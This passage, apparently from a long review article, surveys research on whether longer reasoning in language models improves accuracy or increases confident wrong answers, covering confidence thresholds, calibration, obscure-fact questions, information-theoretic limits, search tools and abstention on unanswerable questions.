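With a threshold of 0, both models answered every question, and their accuracy rose with the reasoning budget. With a threshold of 0.95, they answered few questions at small budgets but got very few of those wrong. At that threshold, longer reasoning produced many more right answers and also raised R1-32B's average confidence in its right answers. The s1-32B model separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

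At high thresholds, however, a larger budget sometimes lowered the accuracy of the answers given. Jurayj and colleagues point out that the model had not necessarily got worse, because it was answering more questions. But if it gave more answers and a smaller share of them were correct, it must have made more confident errors.

Whether the extra answers are worthwhile depends, as before, on the penalty for each wrong answer. In an invented example, a model answers 4 of the 30 problems at a small budget, all correctly, and 16 at a large budget, with 14 right and 2 wrong. With a penalty of 1, the larger budget raises the score from 4 to 12, but with a penalty of 20, it lowers the score from 4 to −26.

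Jurayj and colleagues scored the real results with penalties of 0, 1 and 20 for wrong answers. With no penalty, the two models benefited about equally from longer reasoning. With a penalty of 1, both models scored much higher with the 0.95 threshold than when they answered everything, and R1-32B did much better than s1-32B at large budgets. A gap between the models also appeared at high thresholds with a penalty of 20. Jurayj and colleagues do not claim that 0.95 is the best threshold. If the confidence scores were accurate, the rule for answering under a penalty would put the threshold at only 0.5 for a penalty of 1.

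These results support the claim that a confidence threshold makes longer reasoning more useful. They do not show that longer reasoning reduces confident errors at a fixed threshold, and where accuracy fell, longer reasoning increased those errors. The study does not compare shorter and longer reasoning at the same answer rate, which would show more clearly whether longer reasoning better separated right answers from wrong ones.

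### What 30 problems can establish

A penalty of 20 makes answering worthwhile only if fewer than about 4.8% of answers are wrong. If a model answered all 30 problems correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 9.5% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). It would need 62 right answers in a row to bring that limit below 4.8%. The experiment is therefore too small to show that any combination of budget and threshold is safe at the highest penalty. Testing many budgets doesn't make up for this, because each budget uses the same 30 problems.

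The choice of problems also favours longer reasoning. Jurayj and colleagues chose AIME because longer reasoning improves results on it most consistently, and the models' training prepared them for this kind of mathematics. Every problem has a solution that a model could in principle work out. So the result is good evidence about problems near the edge of a model's ability, but little evidence about questions that lack information or depend on facts the model never learned.

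### Letting an attempt finish

A later study, *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), examined what happens when a budget runs out before the model has finished. It used 19,200 recorded attempts by the model gpt-oss-20b at 120 competition problems from four sets, including AIME. It simulated a system that makes one attempt after another until it has spent its budget, then gives the most common finished answer or abstains if there is none. One version stops exactly at the budget, and the other lets the current attempt finish.

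The difference was largest with a budget of 4,000 tokens and recordings made under an instruction to reason at length.

| | Stop at 4,000 tokens | Finish the current attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 18.5% | 61.6% |
| Wrong answers | 0.9% | 6.4% |
| Abstentions | 80.5% | 32.0% |
| Error rate when answering | 4.7% | 9.4% |
| Average tokens used | 4,000 | 18,729 |

Letting the attempt finish turned many abstentions into right answers, and every answer that was already right stayed right. It also turned abstentions into wrong answers on 5.5% of the questions. The system gained about eight right answers for each additional wrong one, so the change is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 but not if it is 20. Finishing the attempt used 4.7 times as many tokens.

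The system abstained here because it had no finished answer, whereas in the threshold experiment it abstained when its confidence was below the threshold. Most of the gain therefore came from giving the model enough tokens to complete its first attempt. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, letting the last attempt finish improved accuracy by only 1.25 percentage points.

The extra attempt did harm some answers in other conditions. The researchers also tried choosing the attempt with the highest average log-probability instead of the most common answer, using recordings made under an instruction to reason briefly and a budget of 32,000 tokens. The extra attempt then corrected 14 of 2,400 simulated outcomes and spoiled 31, so a more probable attempt is not always a better one. This score covers all the text of an attempt, however, while Jurayj and colleagues used only the answer's tokens.

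### When longer reasoning loses a right answer

A model can reach the right answer, continue reasoning and then change it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens by making models answer after every step of their reasoning. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 gave the right final answer 58.3% of the time, but it would have been right 91.7% of the time if it had stopped at the first step where its answer was right. For InternS1, the figures were 38.9% and 72.2%. For both models, a third of attempts reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one.

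These figures overstate what a real system could gain, because only someone with the answer key knows when to stop. They are also rough, since the percentages would fit as few as 12 scored attempts for Qwen3 and 18 for InternS1. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that needs no answer key, using models that solve problems with pictures. The rule stopped the reasoning once the answer had stayed the same for a set number of steps. Waiting for five unchanged steps roughly halved the length of the reasoning but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and waiting for two lowered it to 63.2%. A stable answer was evidently not a reliable sign of a correct one. Repeated sampling has the same weakness when a model repeats its errors.

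Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, made models reason far longer than usual by adding "Wait" each time a model was about to stop. They tested three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024 and two easier sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, a set of school problems, the smallest model normally used 385 tokens and got 82.2% right. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. Its final answers also became more varied, with their entropy rising from 0.23 at 385 tokens to 2.79 at 6,136.

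Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early improvement is largely an illusion caused by this greater variety. In their simplified model, answers are points on a line, and an answer earns more reward the closer it is to the best point. Both the answers and the reward follow bell curves, which gives

average reward = exp(−d² / 2s) / √(2πs),

where d is the distance between the centres of the two curves and s is the sum of their variances. If the answers cluster far from the best point, spreading them out puts more of them near it, and the average reward rises until s equals d². Beyond that, more and more answers land too far away on either side, and the reward falls.

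The formula reproduces the rise and fall, but it does not establish that the early gains are an illusion. In mathematics a nearly correct answer gets no credit, and random guesses among a thousand possible numbers would almost never be right. Greater variety in the answers explains the later decline more convincingly. It also suggests that a threshold could help, because the model gives each answer a lower probability on average as its answers become more varied. Ghosal and colleagues did not test a threshold, but they found a better use for the same computation. With about 16,000 tokens per GSM8K problem, a single forced line of reasoning lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points from its normal level, while a majority vote among several separate attempts raised it by 10.1.

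Evidence of a decline is weaker for the two models that Jurayj and colleagues used. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 60 AIME problems with up to 16,000 tokens. R1-32B's accuracy rose from 53.8% at 8,000 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9%, a drop of about half a problem. The paper also reports that, beyond about 7,000 tokens, R1-32B changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, but its counts cannot be correct as published. From 1,000 tokens onwards, it lists 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong, a net gain of 111 right answers on a set of 60 problems.

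The gains and losses in these studies can both be real. A short budget interrupts work that would have led to an answer, so extending it helps. Adding "Wait" long after a model has finished gives it more chances to replace a right answer than to find one it had missed.

### Reasoning and calibration

A threshold works best if confidence matches accuracy, and studies disagree about whether reasoning improves the match. Yoon, Kim and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025). Each model answered questions and stated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". By their count, the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons across six sets of questions.

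The advantage was less consistent in mathematics, which accounted for two of the three exceptions they discuss. The table shows results on two sets of mathematics questions for the 32-billion-parameter R1 model and Qwen2.5 Instruct, an ordinary model from the same family.

| | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 48.5% | 0.230 | 0.621 |
| SuperGPQA mathematics, R1 | 59.2% | 0.115 | 0.677 |
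| MMLU-Pro mathematics, Qwen2.5 | 66.9% | 0.094 | 0.806 |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics, R1 | 78.5% | 0.105 | 0.842 |

R1's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better on both sets, but its calibration error was lower on only one. At an AUROC of 0.677, many wrong answers also had higher stated confidence than right ones.

The two models differ in their training as well as in how much they reason. Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off. When it answered trivia questions and gave its confidence in words alone, reasoning reduced its calibration error from 0.169 to 0.079. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length. Yoon and colleagues used another model to remove the alternatives R1 had considered and the steps it had retracted from its reasoning on trivia questions. R1's calibration error then rose from 0.042 to 0.161,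 although its accuracy barely changed. Forcing reasoning models to continue by adding "Wait" did not reliably improve calibration.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a more negative conclusion with a different task. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and asked it to guess whether experts had assigned each one low, medium, high or very high confidence. As the reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, the model's overestimate of the experts' confidence rose from 6% to 21.3%. Its accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a budget of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576.

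The model also became more overconfident with a longer budget when it judged how strong the evidence was that various substances cause cancer. These errors concern other people's confidence. A model can guess that climate scientists are very sure of a statement while giving its own guess a low probability, and the study did not measure that probability. The results give reason to doubt that longer reasoning makes a model more cautious in general, but they don't show that a threshold on the model's own confidence would fail in mathematics.

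## Longer reasoning on obscure facts

A model cannot work out an obscure fact from the question the way it can work out the answer to a competition problem. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on questions about obscure facts and found that longer reasoning often produced more wrong answers, mainly because the models declined fewer questions.

### Fourteen models without outside sources

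Without search or other outside sources, the 14 models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric, and all 824 in FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"). Many FRAMES questions combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

The researchers lengthened the reasoning in different ways for different models. The OpenAI models and Grok-3 mini have effort settings, which the researchers raised from low to high. They raised the limit on reasoning tokens from 256 to 2,048 for Gemini 2.5 and from 1,024 to 4,096 for Claude Sonnet 4. They made the R1-Distill and Qwen3 models continue reasoning by adding "Wait" up to 12 times.

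The researchers told twelve of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They left this instruction out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which declined more than 80% of the questions when given it. The results for these two models therefore show how often they abstain without being told to.

On SimpleQA, longer reasoning raised the share of wrong answers by more than 15 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, about 9 for GPT-5 and about 25 for gpt-oss-20b, a smaller OpenAI model with published parameters. The share fell for Grok-3 mini and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy did not improve consistently in either group.

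Zhao and colleagues also report an F-score, which combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy on the questions answered. If c, i and n are the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

GPT-5's F-score on SimpleQA stayed at around 52% even when it used ten times as many reasoning tokens. The number of wrong answers could still have risen, because the F-score penalises them lightly. At 52%, the score stays the same if the model gives 9 more wrong answers per 100 questions and only about 3 more right ones. That change is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about a third of the benefit from a right one.

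### Errors that replace abstentions

To find the cause, the researchers compared each model's replies to the same questions at two levels of reasoning and classified the changes in outcome. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new errors on SimpleQA came from questions it had declined at low effort. For Grok-3 mini, 93.1% of the errors that disappeared at high effort became abstentions. With more reasoning, gpt-oss-20b made more errors and Grok-3 mini made fewer, but in both cases the main change was in how often the model answered.

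Longer reasoning can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) examines cases in which a model answers correctly without reasoning but incorrectly with it. For gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA, such cases can account for at most 5% of the new errors.

Many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstentions at small budgets came from unfinished reasoning. One question was about the amount of the bond on which a Florida jail released Jeffrey Epstein in July 2006. With a budget of 256 tokens, the model ran out while still planning how to find the figure, and replied "I don't know". With 512 tokens, it finished and answered $2,000,000, but the right answer was $3,000. The small budget prevented an error here, much as it did in mathematics when a system had no finished answer, but it would have prevented a right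 answer in the same way.

The same tendency appears in medicine, though more weakly. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found that switching on reasoning in Qwen models made them slightly less likely to abstain and slightly more accurate on two sets of medical questions.

### How a guess gathers support

In some of the reasoning traces, the model made up evidence. One SimpleQA question is about the year the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a Fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years between 2009 and 2014, settled on 2012 as its best guess, wrote that it was uncertain and declined to answer. At high effort, it considered 2008, 2004 and 2005, then produced a supposed memory of reading that Mylopoulos became a Fellow in 2005, followed by a supposed line from his CV and a supposed entry on the AAAI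 website. It repeatedly wrote that it needed to be sure, and each time it settled the doubt with another such recollection. It answered 2005, but the correct year is 1993. It had also written that the AAAI named its first Fellows in 2001, which would have ruled out the correct answer.

The longer trace for the Epstein question has the same fault. It describes several news organisations agreeing on the figure of $2 million, although the model could not consult any of them.

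In another example, the model produced the necessary fact but rejected it. A FRAMES question asks for the central villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years earlier. The answer is Handsome Jack, from the 2012 game *Borderlands 2*. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b dated *Wonderlands* to 2024, chose a game from 2014 and named an alien spaceship as its villain. Partway through, the trace included the correct release dates, 2012 for *Borderlands 2* and 2022 for *Wonderlands*, but then rejected the idea that they were ten years apart.

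Zhao and colleagues compare the patterns in these traces to confirmation bias, the human tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In an earlier version of their abstract, they wrote that longer reasoning can induce this bias, but in the revised version they write only that the patterns are consistent with it. The weaker wording is justified, because a few selected traces can't show how often this happens or whether the invented support causes the wrong answer.

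*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From low to high reasoning, calibration error on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. When every answer is wrong, calibration error equals average confidence, so both models became more confident in their wrong answers.

In the second study, *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) checked the facts stated in reasoning traces. They took 100 traces for each question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted the factual claims and had a model with web search verify each one. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, 41.4% of traces with only true claims led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false claim. On simpler questions built from templates, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

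Hard questions could produce both false claims and wrong answers, which would explain some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues therefore compared traces for the same question and still found fewer right answers after false claims. This makes it more likely that false claims cause wrong answers, but does not prove it, because an attempt that starts badly may produce a false claim and a wrong answer for the same reason.

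### The information limit

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why longer reasoning adds so little accuracy. A model's parameters do not change while it answers a question, so every token of its reasoning depends only on the question, the parameters and random sampling. If the parameters contain no information about a person's birthday, the reasoning can't contain any either, however long it continues.

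The argument uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A birthday that could fall on any of 365 equally likely dates has log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, of uncertainty. Knowing the month removes about 3.6 of those bits. Let A be the correct answer, M the trained model, T the full text of its reasoning and samples, and R its final reply. For any given question,

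I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M),

where I(A; R) is the mutual information between the answer and the reply, and so on.

The proof applies the data-processing inequality twice. This is the standard result that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. First, the system computes R from T, perhaps with added randomness, so R can't carry more information about the answer than T does. Second, the model generates T, and once the model is fixed, the true answer doesn't affect which tokens come next, so T can't carry more information about the answer than M does. The limit covers repeated sampling as well as longer reasoning, because T can contain any number of samples.

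A second standard result, Fano's inequality, turns the limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If there are m equally likely candidate answers and the model has I bits of information about the right one, then

P(no right answer) ≥ 1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m.

Here, an abstention counts as a failure to answer correctly. If the model knows nothing about a birthday, I is 0 and the formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88%. The true rate is 99.7%, because a random guess is right once in 365 times. The bound is therefore loose, and it becomes looser with partial knowledge. A model that knows only the month will fail about 97% of the time, but the bound guarantees only 46%.

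With no knowledge, the wrong-answer share is easy to calculate exactly:

wrong-answer share = answer rate × 364/365.

If longer reasoning raises the answer rate from 20% to 60% while the error rate among answered questions stays at 99.7%, the share of all questions answered wrongly rises from about 19.9% to 59.8%. Over 1,000 such questions, the model gives about 399 more wrong answers and one more right one.

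Birthdays are an extreme case. Zhao and colleagues use Kalai and colleagues' idea of an "arbitrary fact", for which every candidate answer is equally likely and no other fact gives a clue. The answers to many real questions are easier to guess. If most winners of a prize come from one country, a model can often be right by guessing that country, even if it knows nothing about the particular winner.

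### Why the limit does not force errors

The theorem limits how many answers can be right, but it doesn't require a model to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, even if it has no information about any birthday. In the example above, wrong answers increased only because the answer rate was assumed to have risen, which the theorem does not predict.

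A model can also contain information about its own ignorance. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, and their disagreement is a sign that it doesn't know the answer. More computation could bring out such evidence and lead a model to decline to answer more often. The information limit allows this. Zhao and colleagues say they observed changes in how often models answer but did not derive them from their theory.

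In the paper's appendix on parallel sampling, five models answered each question up to 15 times, and the most common reply counted as the answer. Accuracy hardly changed for most models, but the share of wrong answers fell for all five, by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini, about 5 for o3-mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. On SimpleQA, most of the avoided errors became abstentions (73.9% for GPT-5 mini and 96.7% for Qwen3-8B). Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception on FACTS Parametric, where two-thirds of its avoided errors became right answers.

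The vote probably favours abstention because wrong answers split among many candidates, while every "I don't know" counts towards the same reply. If five of 15 attempts decline to answer and the other ten name ten different years, the abstention wins. Voting has the same information limit as longer reasoning but reduced errors in all five models, so the limit can't be causing the increase in errors often seen with longer reasoning.

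The reduction is expensive. If L is 4 and a right answer is worth ten cents, 8 fewer errors per 100 questions save about 3.2 cents per question. The method saves money only if each of the 14 extra answers costs less than about a quarter of a cent.

Long reasoning about a fact may be a sign that the model's answer is doubtful and that it should decline. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 791,060 obscure facts from Arabic Wikipedia, in Arabic and English. They counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's answers were right, usually out of eight. In Arabic, two of the three reasoning models used about twice as many reasoning tokens on unknown facts as on known ones. gpt-oss-120b averaged 412 tokens on unknown facts and 210 on known ones, and Gemma 4 12B averaged 1,062 and 561. The third, Qwen3.6,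 showed no such difference, so the sign is not universal.

Training may explain why models answer more after reasoning for longer, if the theorem doesn't. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports evidence that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, makes models less likely to abstain. It also describes a dispute over whether models that have gone through full post-training hallucinate more. Training alone can't explain why the same model declines a question at low effort and answers it at high effort, or why Grok-3 mini does the opposite. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause open.

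### Adding a search tool

Zhao and colleagues distinguish information-limited questions, where the system has little information about the answer, from compute-limited questions, where it has the information but has not yet found or combined it. Longer reasoning should help only with compute-limited questions.

They tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, whose answers are hard to find and depend on several clues. A typical question describes a 2023 article about an animated film from the 1980s, adds that someone with the same name as the article's author won an architecture medal, and asks for the film's title. The model could search a collection of documents in one condition and had only its parameters in the other.

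| GPT-5 mini with search | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 41.2% | 53.0% |
| Wrong answers | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| Abstentions | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| Error rate when answering | 28.7% | 13.1% |

When the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens without search, its accuracy did not change, but its share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

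With search, the model answered slightly more often and still made half as many errors, so abstention does not explain the improvement. This is the study's clearest case of extra computation reducing confident errors, but some of the improvement comes from the documents. A model that works longer with a search tool can also find more evidence, and the comparison does not separate the effect of further searches from the effect of further thought about what the model had already found. The result is consistent with the theorem, because with a search tool the limit becomes the information in the model and the documents together.

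Lacombe and colleagues found a similar contrast when models judged how confident climate scientists were in statements about the climate. Reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time without search, while a system with search reached 89.3%. The climate reports print the experts' confidence next to many statements, so the system with search may often have looked up the answer.

Some questions also take more computation to answer correctly even when the model doesn't search. One FRAMES question asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten, had she been born three years earlier. With 256 reasoning tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson. Across FRAMES, 71.5% of the errors that Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided with the larger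 budget became right answers, because the model had the facts but needed more tokens to combine them.

### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

More computation can help a model answer even a question about a single fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested whether models store facts that they fail to recall. They chose 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to supply the next words or answer a question about them. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For instance, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig there.

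By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered at most about 20% of the facts that a model had not stored, perhaps because the model inferred them from other facts or because the storage test had missed them. This fits the information limit, since reasoning helped mainly where the parameters already held the answer.

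A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model lacks the information needed to answer. Calderon and colleagues found that rare facts were nearly as likely as popular ones to be stored in the leading models' parameters, but were much harder for the models to recall. Reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 percentage points and of popular facts by 11.3.

Aijaz and colleagues conclude instead that the knowledge was missing, because models in their test almost never produced the right answer to an unknown fact in any of the eight attempts. But models would often fail in the same way on facts they had stored but could not recall, and Aijaz and colleagues concede that the difference may not matter in practice. The two studies also used different facts and models. The open models that Aijaz and colleagues tested have 8 to 120 billion parameters and probably store fewer obscure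 facts than the leading commercial models. In the Wikipedia test, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had not stored 23% of the facts.

Gekhman and colleagues investigated how reasoning helps with facts that require no calculation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it matched the original reasoning's length. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 20.6% with no reasoning to 26.2% with this filler. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came at least partly from the processing that each extra token allows. The benefit increased with filler length up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined as the length rose to 16,384.

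Real reasoning did better than filler because it produced related facts. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers took the facts from this trace, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model then answered correctly, but it gave another wrong name when supplied with filler of the same length. The risk described earlier arises because the model generates these related facts itself, and some are false.

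In most of their results, Gekhman and colleagues count a question as correct if any of up to 100 attempts is right. This measure helps show what a model can recall, but it also rewards varied guessing. A model that guessed a birthday at random 100 times would be right at least once 24% of the time. The increase in accuracy on single attempts is harder to explain by guessing. Neither measure counts abstentions, so the study does not show whether a user would see fewer confident errors.

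A model's size and the difficulty of the facts matter too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that reasoning raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on TriviaQA from 45.2% to 60.1%, and that training the model to reason better about trivia raised it further, to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, the same training changed accuracy only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance. This is the model whose wrong-answer share on SimpleQA rose by about 25 points with longer reasoning. Reasoning evidently helps it recall common trivia, but it knows so few of the SimpleQA answers that nearly every additional answer it gives after longer reasoning is wrong.

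### A little reasoning and a lot

Zhao and colleagues also compared no reasoning, or almost none, with a small amount. Extra reasoning looks better in this comparison than in the one between small and large amounts. The table shows results on SimpleQA, where the reasoning averaged between about 190 and 620 tokens.

| Model | Right, without → with | Wrong, without → with | Abstained, without → with |
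|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 55.4% → 43.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 82.4% → 40.6% | 2.6% → 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 58.3% → 29.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 39.5% → 27.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 77.1% → 30.0% | 19.1% → 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 47.4% → 63.5% |

GPT-5 is the only model that both answered more often and made fewer errors. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 55% to 26%. In the other five models, errors and abstentions moved in opposite directions. The two Qwen models made far fewer errors but didn't get any more answers right.

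The next increase in reasoning reversed some of these gains. If GPT-5's later rise of about 9 points started from its low-effort result, its wrong-answer share at high effort was around 24%, almost the same as with minimal reasoning. It still gave about twice as many right answers as with minimal reasoning. A small amount of reasoning seems to let the model recall much of what it can, and more reasoning seems to add mostly guesses.

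Errors do not always rise with effort, even in the same family of models. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models handle things that do not exist, found that gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low. Aijaz and colleagues found fewer wrong answers from gpt-oss-120b as effort increased.

| gpt-oss-120b, obscure facts in Arabic | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
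| Right answers | 17.9% | 21.6% | 23.8% |
| Wrong answers | 80.8% | 75.9% | 73.6% |
| Abstentions | 1.3% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| Reasoning tokens per question | 82 | 370 | 1,499 |

The instructions probably explain much of the difference from the SimpleQA result. Aijaz and colleagues told the model only to answer concisely, and it declined hardly any questions at low effort. There were therefore almost no abstentions for longer reasoning to turn into errors, and each additional fact the model recalled usually replaced a wrong answer. Most models in the other study were allowed to decline, and gpt-oss-20b did so more often at low effort than at high effort.

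The figures for high effort are probably too favourable. Nearly half of the attempts at that setting ran out of tokens before the model finished reasoning, and the comparison leaves out questions with too few usable attempts. The automatic grader also misjudged about 13% of this model's answers in the main test, mostly by rejecting right ones, so the direction of change is more certain than the levels. Even on these figures, the extra computation helped little. The model used 456 reasoning tokens for each right answer at low effort and 6,296 at high effort, and in English, going from medium to high effort lowered the wrong-answer share by only 0.6 percentage points.

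## Longer reasoning on questions that cannot be answered as asked

Unlike questions about obscure facts, which a model might answer from memory or with a search tool, some questions have no right answer as asked, because the user left out something essential or assumed something false. Longer reasoning cannot make these questions answerable as asked. It could help a model notice the problem, but experiments so far have mostly found that it doesn't.

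### AbstentionBench

AbstentionBench, the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, covering six reasons to abstain. In the example of the dog that needs 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, the right dose is 25 mg if the dog weighs 5 kg and 150 mg if it weighs 30 kg. A model that assumes a weight of 10 kg will answer 50 mg, which is correct arithmetic but twice what the smaller dog needs and a third of what the larger one needs.

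The researchers made some questions unanswerable by deleting information. In three sets of mathematics and science questions, they removed everything before the final question. In MediQ, a set of medical questions, they removed the description of the patient. They also kept the complete versions, so the benchmark also tests whether a model abstains when it should answer.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a sample. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. The remaining share is the model's guess rate.

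The best of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the unanswerable questions on average. Most models rarely abstained on answerable ones. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a dataset of questions about unknowable things to almost zero on the MediQ dataset. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the unanswerable questions.

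### Training a model to reason

Training a model to reason changes its parameters, which affects every later answer. A larger reasoning budget only lets the model write more before it answers, without changing its parameters. The two can affect abstention differently.

To measure the effect of training, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them.

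| Model | Right answers, answerable questions | Abstentions, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| Its reasoning version, DeepSeek R1 Distill | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 75% | 71% |
| Its reasoning version, s1.1 | 80% | 43% |

The reasoning versions answered more questions correctly but abstained much less. Abstention fell by an average of 24 percentage points (reported in the paper as "24%"). Relative to their starting levels, the two models abstained 30% and 39% less often. Abstention also fell on mathematics and science questions, the subjects that this kind of training emphasises.

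Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what share of users' questions are unanswerable. If the extra right answers all replaced wrong ones and a wrong answer loses 4 units, DeepSeek R1 Distill gains 0.15 units over the ordinary Llama model on an average answerable question and loses 0.80 on an average unanswerable one. It therefore scores higher overall if fewer than about 16% of questions are unanswerable. For s1.1, the limit is about 18%.

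Some of the fall in abstention may come from the extra reasoning, because the reasoning models could write up to 4,000 tokens before answering and the ordinary models had no separate reasoning stage. The judge's reliability is also less certain for reasoning models, because the sample with human labels contained none of their replies. The fall is not inevitable, since OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 66% of unanswerable questions, close to GPT-4o's 69%, although these two are not a matched pair.

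Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues found a similar pattern in six pairs of mostly newer models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, 2026). The ordinary versions were better at abstaining on unanswerable questions than at answering the others correctly. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, even though they had been told that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as they noticed.

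### A larger budget for the same model

Kirichenko and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning length by interrupting s1.1's reasoning at five points between 512 and 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, the model answered more of the answerable questions correctly but did not abstain more often on the unanswerable ones. Abstention stayed about level on school mathematics problems with everything before the final question removed, and fell on a set of word problems with less obvious gaps.

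The result may be level because the first set is easy. A question that asks for a total without mentioning any quantities is plainly incomplete, and even Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of such problems, which leaves little room for improvement.

DeepSeek R1 Distill also tended to abstain less with a larger budget on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. On the word problems, it often finished reasoning in fewer than 512 tokens, so raising the limit changed little.

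On science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of mathematics questions, the rate varied by at most three percentage points. OpenAI does not disclose what the effort setting changes inside the system, so the peak at medium effort is hard to interpret. The evidence that a larger reasoning budget reduces abstention is weaker than the evidence that training for reasoning reduces it.

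### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Reasoning models often write that information is missing and then answer anyway. When Kirichenko and colleagues let the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found many more expressions of uncertainty on unanswerable questions. It also found more on answerable questions, especially from s1.1, whose developers encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work. A rule that made a model abstain whenever it expressed doubt would therefore block some right answers.

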